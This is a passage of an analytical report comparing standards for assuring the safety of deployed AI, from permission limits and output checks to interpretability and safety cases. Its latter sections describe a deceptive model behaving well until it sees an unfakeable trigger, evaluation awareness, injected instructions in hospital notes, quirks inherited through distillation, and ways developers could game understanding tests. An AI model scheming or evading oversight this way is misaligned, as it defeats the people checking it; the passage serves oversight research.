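Anthropic uses evidence about training as well as behaviour, as Hubinger and Wasil et al. want. But a regulator could not compare "very unlikely" with a limit of 1 in 100,000. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may be more aware of being evaluated than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

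Independent checking was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

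The table brings together the results for the four systems.

| System | What people must know | Evidence that could show it | Available today? | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier | Accuracy on local patients, reliance on irrelevant clues | Local and outside scans, comparison with later diagnoses | Yes | Run it silently |
| Credit-scoring model | Whether scores predict repayment for current applicants | The formula, repayment records, trial loans | Yes, though trial loans cost money | Staff decide the affected cases |
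| Discharge-summary writer | Rate of harmful errors and omissions, share that clinicians catch | Trials on local records with planted errors, repeated after updates | Yes | Clinicians write the summaries |
| General agent | Abilities, conduct on new tasks, hidden intentions | Fine-tuned tests, simulated use, inspection proven on models with identical outputs | Partly for abilities and common failures, no for hidden intentions | Restrict its tasks and permissions, or do not deploy it |

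### Narrowing as a substitute for understanding

An operator who cannot get this evidence for the general agent can reduce how much they need to know about it. Limits on permissions are especially useful because some of them work regardless of what the model is trying to do. For example, if an agent can pay at most €50 at a time and a person reviews its payments after every 20, it can lose at most €1,000 between reviews. The limit must be enforced by software that the agent cannot change, and it does not prevent harmful messages or code.

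Checking outputs works well when checking is easier than doing the task. A clinician can compare a dose with the patient's record in seconds, but may need an hour to confirm that a summary of a long illness leaves out nothing important. The hospital could reduce the checking by having ordinary software copy the list of medicines from the record, so that the model writes only the account of what happened.

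Restricting inputs is harder with a language model. If the discharge-summary system accepted only fixed fields, such as diagnosis codes and test results, testers could cover its inputs much more fully, but it would lose the doctors' notes that make a summary useful. If it accepts notes and letters, someone outside the hospital can write text that the model might treat as an instruction.

The hospital could also replace the general model with a smaller one trained only to find medicines and follow-up appointments in notes. It would have fewer untested abilities and could produce little besides a list. But each job would need its own model, and developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. In the experiments with planted quirks, models picked up a quirk this way.

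A general model keeps its other abilities when it is built into a narrow system, so if the vendor adds a chat window or a connection to the hospital's email, the hospital has to treat the change as a new deployment. An update by the model's developer can also change the system, even if its job stays the same.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, in which an imaginary company wants an AI agent to write the code for robots that work alongside people. The danger is that the agent schemes against the company. The code controls machines that can injure someone, even though writing code for one product sounds like a narrow use. If the company later discovers a problem and switches off the agent, the code will still be in the robots the company has already sold.

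The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe under stated conditions. Barrett and colleagues report that developers do not currently make these available to customers. The company therefore has to build its own case around a component it knows little about. Barrett and colleagues also warn against a case that is coherent only because it defines the system more narrowly. The robot company could make its argument look much better by leaving out the robots and defining its system as an agent that suggests code and a programmer who approves it.

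### Where the proposals disagree

The domain component of Verification Coverage would not by itself block open-ended use of the general agent. If an operator declared the authorised use to be "any task", every request would fall within it, and domain coverage would be perfect. The agent would then have to be blocked on verifier strength, because nobody can check everything it might do.

Under affirmative safety, a developer could in principle win approval for a general model as a whole if its evidence were strong enough. A regulator could stop the developer before training began, whereas Verification Coverage applies only when somebody wants to use a system. Hubinger's standard depends on what the model can do, so the developer would have to meet it even if the model were used for a narrow task. If the discharge-summary vendor had built its product on a highly capable model, Konrad and colleagues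 would look at the hospital's checks, while Hubinger would still want the model's original developer to show that it understood the model.

Amodei would like the most capable models to pass an inspection, but he does not yet want the law to require one. He hopes export controls on chips will give researchers more time. The preprint on interpretation tools takes no position on release, but its standard of evidence would make an inspection of the agent hard to rely on, since nobody knows how accurately the tools find faults that researchers did not plant.

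All the standards that rely on understanding carry a risk of false assurance. A developer that scans a model, tries to fix a fault and scans again until the result is clean may have removed the fault or only its visible signs. To tell the difference, it would need a second method that wasn't used in making the fix. Barrett and colleagues see a similar danger in written safety cases, especially when AI helps to produce them. The argument can look coherent because it leaves out awkward facts, and the person who signs it may not understand it.

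Developers might also pass a test of understanding without understanding their model. Hubinger raises this problem with prediction tests like the one Wasil and colleagues suggest. A developer could train a similar model, watch what it does and predict that the original will do the same. Good predictions on ordinary tasks also may not carry over to the cases that matter. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees a signal that evaluators cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor.

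He also finds gaps in two other tests. Causal scrubbing checks an explanation by scrambling the parts of a model that the explanation treats as irrelevant, so a developer could pass by claiming that every part is relevant to everything, which explains nothing. The auditing game with a planted fault measures how good the tools are rather than how well anyone understands the model a company wants to release. The test with 100 look-alike models has the same limitation, so a developer that passed it would still have to apply the tools to its own model and show that the result transfers.

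Barrett and colleagues propose testing the person who makes the decision. That person would have to explain the safety case in their own words, defend it without help from AI, and find the flaw in a plausible but faulty argument. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A hospital manager need not know how a test program works if only its result matters, but would need to understand an assumption that could change the decision. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but not yet given them to anyone. A manager could also understand a safety case fully and pass the tests even though the case is wrong.

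The remaining objection is that no current general-purpose model could meet the stricter standards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, by Nanda, attributes such expectations partly to a double standard, in which people demand rigour from behavioural methods and then assume that interpretability can provide it. Nanda's layered approach would include fine-tuning a model to disclose more and setting traps to expose its intentions. This is more achievable, but it gives regulators no clear threshold for sufficient evidence.

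Hubinger has suggested an easier standard for a world in which AI improves slowly enough. Developers would have to explain exactly why each past failure happened, even if they could not have predicted it. Even this would be demanding, as AISI could not confirm its explanation of Mythos 5's attack without the training data. Ward distinguishes projects where people need to explain accidents afterwards from those where no accident is permissible and people need to predict the system's behaviour. Explaining past failures might be enough for an agent that compares insurance policies, but not for one whose first serious failure could be irreversible.
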